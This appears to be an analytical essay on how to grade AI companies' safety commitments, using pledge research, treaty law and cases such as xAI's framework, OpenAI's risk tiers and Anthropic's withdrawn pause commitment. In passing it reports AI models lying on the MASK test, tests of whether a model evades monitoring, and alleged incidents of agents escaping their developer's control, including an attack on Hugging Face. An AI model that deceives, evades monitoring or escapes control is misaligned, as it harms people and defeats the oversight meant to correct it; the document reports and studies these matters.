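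METR studied the pace of Anthropic's research and the company's claims about risk, but did not grade how well Anthropic kept its commitments. A third-party compliance review would come closer to doing so, because an outside reviewer would check whether a company had followed its own safety framework. Homewood, Williams and colleagues proposed such reviews in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). They argued that reviews could improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company, but could also be expensive, create security risks and damage the company's reputation.

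Even a short public result would help someone grading commitments. The reviewer could state whether the company had restricted access to model weights as promised without naming the staff who have access. Readers would need to know which commitments the reviewer checked, what period the review covered, who paid for it, what the company refused to show, and whether any finding depended on redacted evidence.

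Signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Until then, much of the evidence from inside companies will come from those that choose to let reviewers in. Even a clean audit under the Illinois law may not cover everything a company has promised elsewhere, so evaluators will have to match the auditor's findings to their own list of commitments.

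## Grading a commitment as kept, partly kept or not kept

A grader compares what a company did with what it promised. This is easy if the company did all of it or none of it. Most disputes concern companies that did some of what they promised, so graders need rules for partial fulfilment and should write them before looking at any company's record.

### Three grades

Pledge researchers usually grade a pledge as fully, partially or not fulfilled. Thomson and colleagues give a Dutch example of partial fulfilment. The Labour Party had promised to raise welfare payments in line with private-sector wages, and the Liberal Party had promised to freeze them. The two parties entered the same coalition in 1994, and Labour partially fulfilled its pledge while the Liberals did not fulfil theirs. With only two grades, a researcher would have to call Labour's pledge kept or give it the same grade as the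 Liberals'.

The researchers who studied Italy and Spain recorded only whether a party fulfilled a pledge "at least partially" or not at all, while those who studied the other ten countries used all three grades. To keep every country in their main statistical analysis, Thomson and colleagues merged the top two grades everywhere.

Merging "kept" and "partly kept" was reasonable for explaining differences between governments, but it would hide a lot about AI companies. Suppose one company keeps eight of its ten commitments in full and breaks two, while another keeps two in full, six in part and breaks two. Both score 80% on the merged scale. Recording the three grades separately preserves this difference, and evaluators can still merge them later.

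PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation that has tracked presidents' promises since Barack Obama took office, also has three final ratings: Promise Kept, Compromise and Promise Broken. Its top rating is more generous than the one used in pledge research, because it covers promises that a president "mostly" fulfilled. PolitiFact can rate a promise as broken even if the president fought for a bill that Congress blocked. Before the outcome is clear, it uses labels such as In the Works and Stalled.

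The G7 and G20 Research Groups, based at the University of Toronto, grade governments on how well they keep their summit promises. They give +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 if a government did nothing or did the opposite of its promise. A zero can also mean that the work is still in progress.

| Scale | Top grade | Middle grade | Bottom grade | Unfinished work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
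| Pledge research | Fully fulfilled | Partially fulfilled | Not fulfilled | Usually waits for the end of the term |
| PolitiFact | Promise Kept, including "mostly" | Compromise | Promise Broken | In the Works or Stalled |
| G7 and G20 Research Groups | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| AI commitments | Kept | Partly kept | Not kept | Not yet due |

The Toronto scale suits summits, because the groups report about a year later, when many governments have started work but finished little of it. It would work badly for AI companies, because a zero could mean either that a company missed its deadline with half the work done or that it is on schedule with two years left. PolitiFact's separate labels for unfinished promises are clearer, but a grader of AI companies needs only one such label, "not yet due", since a company that has stalled may still meet its deadline.

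PolitiFact's "mostly" is harder to adopt, because graders have to decide how much counts as "mostly". A simpler rule is to reserve "kept" for commitments that a company fulfilled completely, and to publish the size of any shortfall next to each "partly kept" grade.

### Rules for partial fulfilment

Suppose a government promises to cut a tax rate from 20% to 15% by the end of the year. It could fall short in several ways, and each needs its own rule.

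| What the government does | Grade |
|---|---|
| Cuts the rate to 15% on time | Kept |
| Cuts it to 17.5% on time | Partly kept (half the promised cut) |
| Cuts it to 19% on time | Not kept (a fifth of the promised cut) |
| Cuts it to 15% six months late | Partly kept (late) |
| Cuts it to 15%, but only for employees | Partly kept (some taxpayers left out) |
| Cuts it to 15% and adds a new 5% levy on the same income | Kept, with a note |
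| Proposes a cut to 15%, which parliament rejects | Not kept |

A commitment counts as partly kept if the company delivers less than it promised but still a substantial share. The grader should measure the change from where things stood when the company made the promise. For example, if a government promises to cut a rate from 20% to 15% and cuts it to 17.5%, it has delivered half of the promised cut. Someone who compared only 17.5% with 15% might think the government had nearly finished.

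"Partly kept" also needs a minimum, or a cut to 19.9% would earn the same grade as a cut to 15.1%. A quarter of the promised change seems a fair minimum. Any such figure is arbitrary, so the evaluator should fix it in advance and publish the share of the promised change that the developer actually made.

**Late delivery** counts as "partly kept" if what the company promised is still useful when it arrives. An overdue commitment is graded "not kept" until the company delivers. A safety framework that appears three months late can still govern later models, but a test that a company promised to run before releasing a model does much less good afterwards. If the company ties an action to an event without giving a date, the action is due at the event.

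Researchers who study election pledges have also had to decide when a pledge counts as fulfilled. Ahrens (2025) told a team coding election pledges to use the date on which parliament passes a law. A party that promises a tax cut and passes it with a two-year grace period has therefore fulfilled its pledge when the law passes. The coders also repeatedly found pledges that governments had fulfilled after their term ended. Ahrens wanted to count these only if the old government was still in office, waiting for its successor to take over.

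Neither rule transfers directly to companies. Undoing a tax cut takes another law, but a company can quickly abandon a planned safeguard, so a grader should wait until the safeguard is in place before grading the commitment as kept. Companies also need a cut-off because no change of government ends their grading period. Otherwise, a company could improve its grade by keeping a commitment many years late. A cut-off one year after the deadline probably allows enough time.

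**Delivering only some components** of a single item, such as some sections of a report, counts as partly kept. Parts of a commitment that a company could keep or break independently should already be separate entries, each with its own grade.

The hardest rule concerns a company that **follows the letter of a promise but defeats its purpose**. The grader should count the purpose only if the promise states it, because graders who deduct marks for purposes they inferred will soon be grading companies on what they wish the companies had promised. In the tax example, the government cut the rate to 15% as promised, but people would pay as much as before because of the new levy. The grader should write "kept" and add a note about the levy. If the government had promised to cut the rate "so that workers keep more of their pay", the grade would fall to "partly kept".

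Under this rule, a company that promised a safety framework but published a document with no thresholds or safeguards hasn't followed even the letter of its promise, because a document without them isn't a safety framework, whatever its title.

### When the company says the wording was unclear

A company sometimes disagrees with its critics about what it promised. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it classified as High in cybersecurity, without safeguards that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said this interpretation of the framework was wrong but called the framework's wording "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to operate independently for long periods, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability.

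In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher writes that two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording unambiguous. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, one side of the dispute, adds that OpenAI acknowledged it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy.

Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. A similar rule is fair here, because a company writes its own framework and can make it as precise as it likes. The grader should use the meaning an ordinary reader would have taken from the text when the company published it, and ignore a narrower meaning the company offers only once the promise becomes inconvenient. If an ordinary reader couldn't have chosen between two meanings, the grader should use the one more favourable to the company and also publish the result under the other.

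### Five cases

The next five cases illustrate these rules. They should not be used to estimate how often companies keep their commitments, since each attracted attention because a company had apparently fallen short.

| Case | What the company promised | Condition | Deadline | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 20% of the computing power it had secured, for alignment research | None | July 2027 | Not yet due |
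| xAI, 2025 | A revised version of its draft safety framework | None | May 2025 | Partly kept |
| Google, 2025 | A report on each significant new model | Public release of a model within scope | Release, 25 March 2025 | Partly kept |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Details of its risk assessments of each new model | Launch of a covered model | Launch, 3 September 2026 for GPT-6 Astra | Partly kept |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Tests for dangerous capabilities every three months | None | Every three months | Partly kept |

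### OpenAI's computing power for alignment research

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team.

Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never got close to that amount. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. They spoke anonymously, some for fear of losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

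OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. In a letter to US senators later in 2024, it wrote that it had always intended the promise to cover safety work across the company and was still keeping it. This doesn't fit the original announcement very well, since OpenAI had described the new effort as an addition to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. If ordinary safety work counts towards the 20%, OpenAI could have kept much of the promise by carrying on as before.

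Even so, the grade is "not yet due", because OpenAI gave itself four years, which end in July 2027. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. The figure might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it in the fourth year.

The readings require very different amounts of compute. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 chips by July 2023. Under the first reading, alignment researchers get 20 chips for four years, or 80 chip-years. Under the other two, they get 20 chip-years in total. If OpenAI now has 1,000 chips and has supplied only five chip-years so far, it could supply the other 15 in the final year with 1.5% of its chips. Since even the team didn't know which reading was right, a grader can't assume the strictest one.

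The best argument for "not kept" is that most people who read the announcement probably imagined a fifth of those chips at work on the problem throughout the four years. On that reading, OpenAI failed in the first year and can't make up for it by 2027. Election pledges also give some reason for pessimism. *Les promesses électorales* (Duval, 2018), a thesis that analysed 1,431 Canadian pledges, found that governments are far less likely to fulfil a pledge if they haven't done so in the first half of their term. OpenAI is well into the second half of its four years. But the grade shouldn't rest on a forecast, so the evaluator should return to this entry in July 2027.

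The grader will then need OpenAI's internal records or an auditor's account of them. If OpenAI offers only the assurance it gave the senators, the grader will have to label the commitment "cannot be verified".

### xAI's finished safety framework

When xAI signed the Seoul commitments, it promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. That month it published a draft that, according to Gallagher, consisted largely of placeholders. In the draft, xAI wrote that it planned to release a revised version within three months. This commitment is softly worded, but it specifies an action and a date.

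xAI published no new version in May, but released a more complete one in August. Gallagher describes it as six months late, counting from the Seoul deadline, though it was about three months late by the date in xAI's own draft. xAI does not appear to have explained the delay publicly.

The grade is "partly kept" because xAI delivered the framework late, in August. The framework had real content, including a limit on how often a model may lie in a test called MASK, and it could still apply to xAI's later models. The Seoul promise is a separate entry and gets the same grade, because xAI's draft was full of placeholders and did not satisfy the promise in February.

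There is a decent case for "not kept", and it would succeed if xAI had promised to finish the framework before its next major release, but xAI promised only a date. xAI did take six months instead of the three it gave itself. In July it released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, without a finished framework, so the framework came too late to be of any use for that model.

xAI's conduct under the new framework needs its own entry. Gallagher reports that xAI barred itself from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the threshold didn't apply because the model was for coding. Unless the framework contained that exception when xAI released the model, the grade is "not kept". Grok 4.1 Thinking, a later model, scored 49%. That kept the promise, however narrowly, and a reader who thinks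 a 49% rate of lying is far too high has a complaint about the threshold.

### Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2023, Google promised the White House that it would publish a report on every significant new public release within the scope of the commitments. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within scope because it was clearly more powerful than GPT-4 and the other models named in the White House text.

Google opened the model to the public on 25 March 2025 and called the release experimental. On 16 April, 22 days later, it published a short model card, a document that describes a model and its safety tests. A fuller technical report followed in June, when Google made the model generally available. Google attributed the gap to the first release being experimental and said it had tested the model for safety beforehand.

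The White House text sets no deadline for these reports. Since the duty arises with each release, the report was due at the release, and the grade is "partly kept" because the report came three weeks late. It was still useful, but people had already been using the model without it.

Google's best argument for "kept" is that an experimental version is a way of testing a model before its real release, which came in June, so the April card was two months early. That argument would be strong if Google had let only a few testers use the model, but the public could use it from March, and the White House text has no exception for experiments. With such an exception, a company could avoid publishing a report for as long as it kept a model "experimental".

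A similar dispute arose in February 2026. According to Gallagher, Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had committed to running new evaluations whenever an update materially increased performance. A spokesperson first said the older model's evaluations applied, and later said Google had run additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

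If that suspicion is right, users had a new model for seven days before its documentation appeared. But the promise to evaluate and any promise to publish are separate entries. Google's claim that it ran additional evaluations is too general to show whether it kept the promise to evaluate, so that entry is labeled "cannot be verified".

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

The fourth case also raises a legal issue, because SB 53, a Californian law in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

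The law lets companies decide most of what goes into their frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government the power to verify their claims. As California puts the law into practice, it must decide, among other things, how detailed a framework has to be. That choice largely determines how much the duty to comply constrains companies, because a company can hardly violate a framework that makes no specific commitments.

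Companies can also decide which document the duty covers. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework, which Gallagher calls much thinner than its voluntary safety policy. OpenAI designated its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, as its SB 53 framework and kept its older Preparedness Framework alongside it. A grader therefore has to record which document contains each promise.

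In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the allegation and wrote that OpenAI had promised in its new framework to give each new model a risk tier, from one to three, in four categories. The categories are cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, for GPT-5.6 in July or for GPT-6 Astra in September.

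The framework's text makes a weaker commitment than that description suggests. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It set out no tiers for harmful manipulation and called its approach there exploratory. It set out three tiers for loss of control, but called most of them exploratory too. It also did not attach particular safeguards to particular tiers.

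OpenAI promised to "publish details of these assessments" at each launch, either in the model's system card (OpenAI's report on the model's abilities and safety) or elsewhere, but it did not promise to publish the tier numbers.

The coder therefore has two entries. The first is using the tiers internally where practicable, which gets "cannot be verified" because outsiders can't see whether OpenAI did so. The second is publishing details of the assessments, which outsiders can check.

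OpenAI published a good deal about two of the categories when it assessed Astra under its Preparedness Framework. Astra reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, which is almost identical to Tier 3 for cyberattacks in the newer document, so a reader can work out the tier. The High threshold for biological and chemical weapons likewise matches Tier 2.

The real gap is loss of control, of which the Preparedness Framework covers only one part, AI self-improvement. In the new framework, OpenAI wrote that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, without the qualification about what is practicable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has long chapters on relevant evidence, including tests of whether Astra obeys restrictions and can evade monitoring. Two outside organisations, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, also tested its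 alignment. But according to Forlini, OpenAI published no assessment of loss of control as a category.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance with SB 53. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with particular legal requirements. OpenAI had said much the same when it published the framework in May, four months before the accusation about missing tiers, so it didn't invent this explanation in response to it.

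Astra's grade for publication is "partly kept" because OpenAI published details for some components but left out its conclusion on another. The two GPT-5.6 releases need their own entries, although the same reasoning probably applies to them.

OpenAI could argue for "kept" because test results are "details" and it never promised a conclusion. That is a fair reading of one sentence in the framework, but it is less convincing for the framework as a whole, where OpenAI wrote that it uses these assessments to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. Readers who get the test results without the estimate can't tell how OpenAI reached that decision.

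The Midas Project's best argument for "not kept" comes from the law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks and, when they release a new frontier model, to publish a summary of the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under those frameworks, including the results. If OpenAI assessed loss of control and published no result, it may have broken the publication requirement, and if it made no assessment, it didn't follow its framework. The argument is serious, but it concerns a legal duty that the grade doesn't measure. A court could find a violation where a grader finds a promise partly kept, or it could find none because the framework is so loosely worded.

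No court or regulator had publicly ruled on the allegation by early December. OpenAI released its next major model on 17 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is again organised around the Preparedness categories, with sections on biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities.

The day before, the state had sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and that it admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. The title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The introduction concerns the safety of OpenAI's experiments and doesn't mention risk tiers. A grader shouldn't treat the lawsuit as confirmation of the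 Midas Project's allegation. But if the case makes OpenAI's internal assessments public, graders could use them to settle the entry that outsiders can't now verify.

### The shortfalls that Anthropic reported

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, from September 2023, required the company to test its models for dangerous capabilities at least every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic published a review of the framework's first year and listed several ways it had fallen short of the letter of the requirements. It had finished one set of tests three days late. It had been unclear about how and where to record changes to its provisional tests. In some tests it might also have missed standard techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, such as letting the model reason step by step.

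Anthropic argued that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe. It said that it had used the three extra days to improve the tests and that its models were still well below the thresholds that would have required stronger safeguards.

The late tests get the grade "partly kept", with the length of the delay noted beside it. The missing techniques are harder to grade because Anthropic said only that it may have missed them. Without the test records, their grade is "cannot be verified".

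Many people would call the late tests "kept", and the tests would probably meet PolitiFact's standard of "mostly" fulfilled. The three-day delay was about 3% of the interval and seems to have done no harm. It also seems unfair to mark Anthropic down for a lapse that nobody outside the company would have discovered, when a more secretive company would not have been marked down.

But a grader who forgives three days must then decide about ten days, and about the 22 days that Google took. It is better to give all of these delays the same grade and state the length of each. The grader can also note that Anthropic itself supplied the evidence, without changing the grade. If honesty raised the grade, readers could no longer tell from it whether the tests were on time.

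In the same update, Anthropic lengthened the interval between routine tests from three months to six. Under the new rule, the tests would have been almost three months early. The grade doesn't change, because the three-month rule was in force when the tests were due.

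## Judging withdrawn commitments and claims that circumstances changed

A company that hasn't done what it promised usually has an explanation, such as that a rival moved faster, a law failed to pass, or the promise turned out to be a bad idea. Some of these explanations are good, and a grader who ignores them will treat a company that dropped a useless safeguard the same as one that dropped a useful safeguard to save money. But a grader who lets explanations change the grade will favor companies with persuasive spokespeople.

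### Outcome first, reasons second

Pledge researchers, including Thomson and colleagues, separate whether a pledge was fulfilled from whether the party had a good excuse. In Thomson and colleagues' data, the odds of fulfilment were roughly 70% lower for parties in coalitions than for parties governing alone with a majority. A party in a coalition therefore has a real excuse for a poor record, but the researchers still count its unfulfilled pledges as unfulfilled. If they had raised those ratings to allow for the excuse, coalitions would have looked as reliable as single-party governments, and nobody could have measured the effect of sharing power.

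Evaluators of AI companies can do the same with two columns. The first holds the grade or label. The second holds the company's reasons and an assessment of them, neither of which changes the grade or label.

*Promises made, promises kept?* (Schneider and Thomson, 2026) describes how Australia's Labor Party won the 2022 election after promising to keep tax cuts that the previous government had passed, including one mainly for higher earners. In January 2024 the Labor government roughly halved the cut for higher earners and gave the money to people on lower and middle incomes. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the pandemic and the war in Ukraine had affected the economy more than anyone had expected.

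The first column would read "partly kept", because higher earners still got about half of what Labor had promised them. The second would record that living costs had risen, and that the pandemic and the war had both begun before the election. Someone who thinks the new tax cuts were fairer can say so without disputing the grade.

AI companies can also remove a promise before it is due. Whether the label "withdrawn" applies depends on the order of events.

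| What happened | First column |
|---|---|
| The company removes the promise, and the trigger or deadline comes later | Withdrawn |
| The trigger or deadline comes, the company doesn't act, and then it removes the promise | Not kept |
| The company keeps a continuing promise for two years, then removes it | Kept until the removal, withdrawn afterwards |
| The company removes a conditional promise, and outsiders can't tell whether the trigger had already occurred | Withdrawn, with "cannot be verified" for the earlier period |

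"Withdrawn" doesn't imply blame, because a company may have had a good reason to drop a promise. That reason belongs in the second column.

### What makes an excuse a good one

Lawyers, philosophers and political scientists have all studied what happens to a promise when circumstances change.

Under Article 62 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave a treaty because circumstances have changed fundamentally only if it can show that the parties didn't foresee the change, that the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and that the change would "radically" transform what it still has to do under the treaty. A state can't use a change that it caused by breaking its own obligations. Article 65 also requires it to notify the other parties, give its reasons and normally wait at least three months.

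The International Court of Justice applied Article 62 strictly in 1997. Hungary had abandoned a dam project agreed with Czechoslovakia, citing the end of communism, the project's poor economic prospects and new environmental knowledge. The court held that these changes, even taken together, didn't transform Hungary's obligations enough, and that the new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen.

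The standard for treaties is probably too strict for a company's voluntary promise. States negotiate treaties with each other and get something in return, while an AI company usually writes its safety framework alone. But in both cases it matters whether the promiser could have foreseen the change, whether it caused the change, and how much the change affected the promise.

Philosophers have been more forgiving. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick listed conditions under which a promise binds, including that circumstances have not materially changed and that keeping the promise would not harm the recipient or demand a disproportionate sacrifice from the promiser. The recipient can also release the promiser. The public can't easily release an AI company, because nobody can consent on behalf of everyone who heard the promise.

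The duty to people who relied on the commitment remains. T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that someone who leads others to expect something, and has good reason to think they will suffer a significant loss if it doesn't happen, must take reasonable steps to prevent that loss. Keeping the promise is one way to do so, but a timely warning or compensation may also be enough.

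### When voters accept an unfulfilled pledge

*Election Pledges in Multiparty Governments*, by Ylisalo, Matthieß and colleagues, tests which excuses people accept in practice, whereas lawyers and philosophers describe which ones they should accept. The experiments, run in spring 2024, involved 2,269 Finns and 1,359 Germans.

Each person read six short scenarios about an invented party that had joined a majority coalition. The coalition lasted its full term, but the party didn't fulfil a pledge, such as legalising cannabis in Finland or introducing a motorway speed limit in Germany. The researchers randomly varied the obstacles the party faced:

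- how many parties were in the coalition
- whether the party held the office of prime minister (or chancellor) and, in Finland, how large it was
- whether it controlled the relevant ministry
- whether the coalition partners agreed about the pledge
- whether the coalition agreement included the pledge

People then rated how acceptable it was that the party hadn't fulfilled the pledge, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (fully). The average was 4.7 in Finland and 4.1 in Germany.

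Disagreement between the coalition partners raised the rating by about 1.1 points in Finland but only 0.1 in Germany. Finns were about 0.8 points more forgiving of a small party than of the prime minister's party. In both countries, people were more forgiving if the party did not lead the government or if the coalition agreement left the pledge out. Control of the ministry mattered only in Finland, as did the number of parties, though very little.

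People's own opinions often mattered more. Those who agreed with a pledge rated the failure to fulfil it 2.2 points lower in Finland, and 0.9 points lower in Germany, than those who disagreed. But people who wanted the pledge fulfilled generally still took the obstacles into account, and in Finland they sometimes gave the obstacles more weight than the pledge's opponents did. This suggests that people can recognise an obstacle even when they dislike the result.

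The experiments are a limited guide to AI companies. They tested only obstacles concerning a party's power within a coalition, so they don't measure how people react to surprises, rising costs or a company's competitors. Participants also saw the obstacles in a clear table, which voters rarely get.

Schneider and Thomson found that voters had much less sympathy when the obstacle was the world economy. In 69 elections in 14 countries between 1977 and 2015, governing parties lost more votes when they had broken a larger share of their promises. This loss was greater in countries more exposed to the world economy, even though promises are harder to keep there. Schneider and Thomson's explanation is that voters expect politicians to know about global markets and to promise only what they can deliver.

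That explanation fits the Finnish and German results fairly well. A party can't know before an election which partners it will have to govern with, but it knows that its country trades with others. The election data can't show what voters were thinking, so this is only a plausible reading. If it is right, people will accept a lack of power as an excuse much more readily when the promiser couldn't have foreseen it.

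### Six questions

An evaluator can assess an excuse by asking:

1. Did the text allow the change, and did the company meet the text's terms?
2. Could the company have foreseen the event when it made the promise?
3. Was the event outside the company's control?
4. Did the event defeat the purpose of the promise, or only make the promise more expensive to keep?
5. Did the company announce the change, with reasons, before the promise applied?
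6. What did the company offer people who had relied on the promise?

The questions about the text, foresight and notice come mainly from treaty law. The question about control also has support from the voter experiments. Sidgwick's conditions suggest the question about purpose, though he would also have excused a promiser who faced a disproportionate sacrifice. The last question comes from Scanlon.

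The evaluator should answer each question with "yes", "no" or "disputed" and give the evidence, but shouldn't combine the answers into a score, because sometimes one answer matters more than the rest. For example, if a company promised to use a particular safety test and researchers then showed that the test didn't work, the company had a good reason to drop it, even if it could have foreseen the problem. The company still has to tell people that it dropped the test.

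### What Anthropic promised, and what it removed

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, provides the best-documented case of a withdrawn commitment. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter protections for more capable models. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it couldn't comply with the safety procedures for the next level. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the full sentence.

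Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a "clearly bad actor" building more powerful models so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely to follow soon.

In the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic still publicly promised not to "train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. But a footnote greatly widened the exception. Under it, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections.

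The exception required Anthropic to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, report that it no longer contains the commitment to pause. Anthropic now lists many of the stricter safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which it will "strive to advance". It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" (Anthropic, 2026).

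Williams and Freund explain that this reverses the starting point. Under the second version, Anthropic began with strict requirements that it could lower if rivals did not match them. Now it begins with looser requirements and will raise them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. It kept some commitments that don't depend on rivals, including its existing protections against misusing models for chemical and biological weapons.

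The first column should read "withdrawn" from 24 February 2026. Anthropic had not declared that any model had passed a threshold whose safeguards it couldn't meet, so by its own account the duty to pause had never applied. The coder should note that this relies on Anthropic's word. Anthropic has acknowledged that some models had "clearly approached" its thresholds and that it often couldn't tell whether they had passed them, although it says it added the relevant safeguards as a precaution. If evidence later showed that a model had passed a threshold before the withdrawal without the required safeguards, and that Anthropic had not paused, the grade for that period would change to "not kept".

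Other promises that Anthropic removed need their own entries. Under the old policy, for example, Anthropic had promised that once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, the company would make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The coder should also record the wider exception of October 2024 as a weakening. That exception attracted far less attention than the change in 2026, but Williams and Freund point out that it made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle.

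### The case for the change

Anthropic gave three reasons in its announcement. It said that its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, which weakened the public case that the risks were high. It also said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some of the stricter requirements were very hard for one company to meet alone.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy and did so mainly to correct flaws in its design. He doesn't think the models of early 2026 posed a high risk of catastrophe, and he doesn't regard the poor prospects for regulation as new.

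Karnofsky thinks one flaw of the old policy was that it put pressure on Anthropic's judgement. If staff concluded that a model had passed one of the higher thresholds, the company might have to stop developing AI while its rivals continued. That gave staff a reason to conclude that the model had not passed. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he says he felt the pressure. He also argues that a rigid promise can commit a company to the wrong safeguards, because nobody can predict several years ahead which ones will matter most.

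Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, pointed more to competition. In a *Time* interview that thezvi quotes, he said that making unilateral commitments hadn't seemed sensible "if competitors are blazing ahead" and that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone". He denied that Anthropic was making a U-turn.

The evaluator should record these reasons separately because they need different evidence. Competition and politics are changes in circumstances, but a design flaw is a mistake the company made when it wrote the promise, so the company is responsible for it.

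### The critics' reply

Critics mostly accept that Anthropic had the right to revise its policy, but they complain that its employees had told people not to worry about revisions.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. In one public exchange, a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and suggested that the critic hadn't read the policy.

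After version 3 appeared, Hubinger said he had only meant that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, also thought critics had taken the exchange out of context. But Thomas conceded that much of the first version's text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than version 3 does. He said this showed "pretty poor judgement" and included himself in the criticism. Karnofsky, too, accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

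People also disagree about what such commitments originally meant. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, a discussion on LessWrong, commenters argued about an earlier text on "if-then" commitments, which described companies as promising that "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development". One commenter thought it would be odd to read this as applying only if other companies also delayed. Another had pointed out that the same text discussed escape clauses and described government policy as the likely source of most of the benefit.

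The most natural reading of Anthropic's text is that the company promised to pause while the policy was in force and kept the right to change the policy. On that reading, Anthropic didn't break the promise by removing it, but many people had good reason to expect it to last. Habryka's conversations were private, so they don't belong in the scored list. Thomas's and Karnofsky's concessions are the best evidence that the expectation was widespread, because they are public and both people had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

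### Questions with fairly clear answers

**A clause allowing revisions does little to excuse a withdrawn commitment.** Every version of Anthropic's policy let the company revise it, and thezvi reports that the board approved the new version, though only shortly before publication. But all the frameworks that METR studied allow updates, so if such a clause were enough, no company could ever be at fault for withdrawing a commitment.

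Anthropic did not use the exception for rivals, so it never had to show that another developer had passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and the two duties never formally applied. Karnofsky considered waiting until Anthropic needed the exception, but feared that using it would cause no useful alarm and would teach other developers to drop their commitments when they became inconvenient. He may be right, but because Anthropic never used the exception, it can't cite the exception's existence as proof that it met the terms.

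Anthropic foresaw the main problem. It wrote in its announcement that it had recognised from the start that some later safeguards "would likely be difficult or impossible for Anthropic to accomplish unilaterally". The exception in the first version shows it had also considered reckless rivals. The company did not expect its thresholds to prove so ambiguous or governments to do so little. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher quoted by thezvi, wrote that "we misjudged what the environment would look like at this point". Under Article 62, misjudging a known risk would not normally count as an unforeseen change.

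**Anthropic announced the change, with detailed reasons, before the commitment applied by its own account.** Even thezvi, who believes Anthropic broke its promises in an important sense, thanked it for announcing the change in advance. A company that stayed silent until it needed to pause would deserve much harsher treatment.

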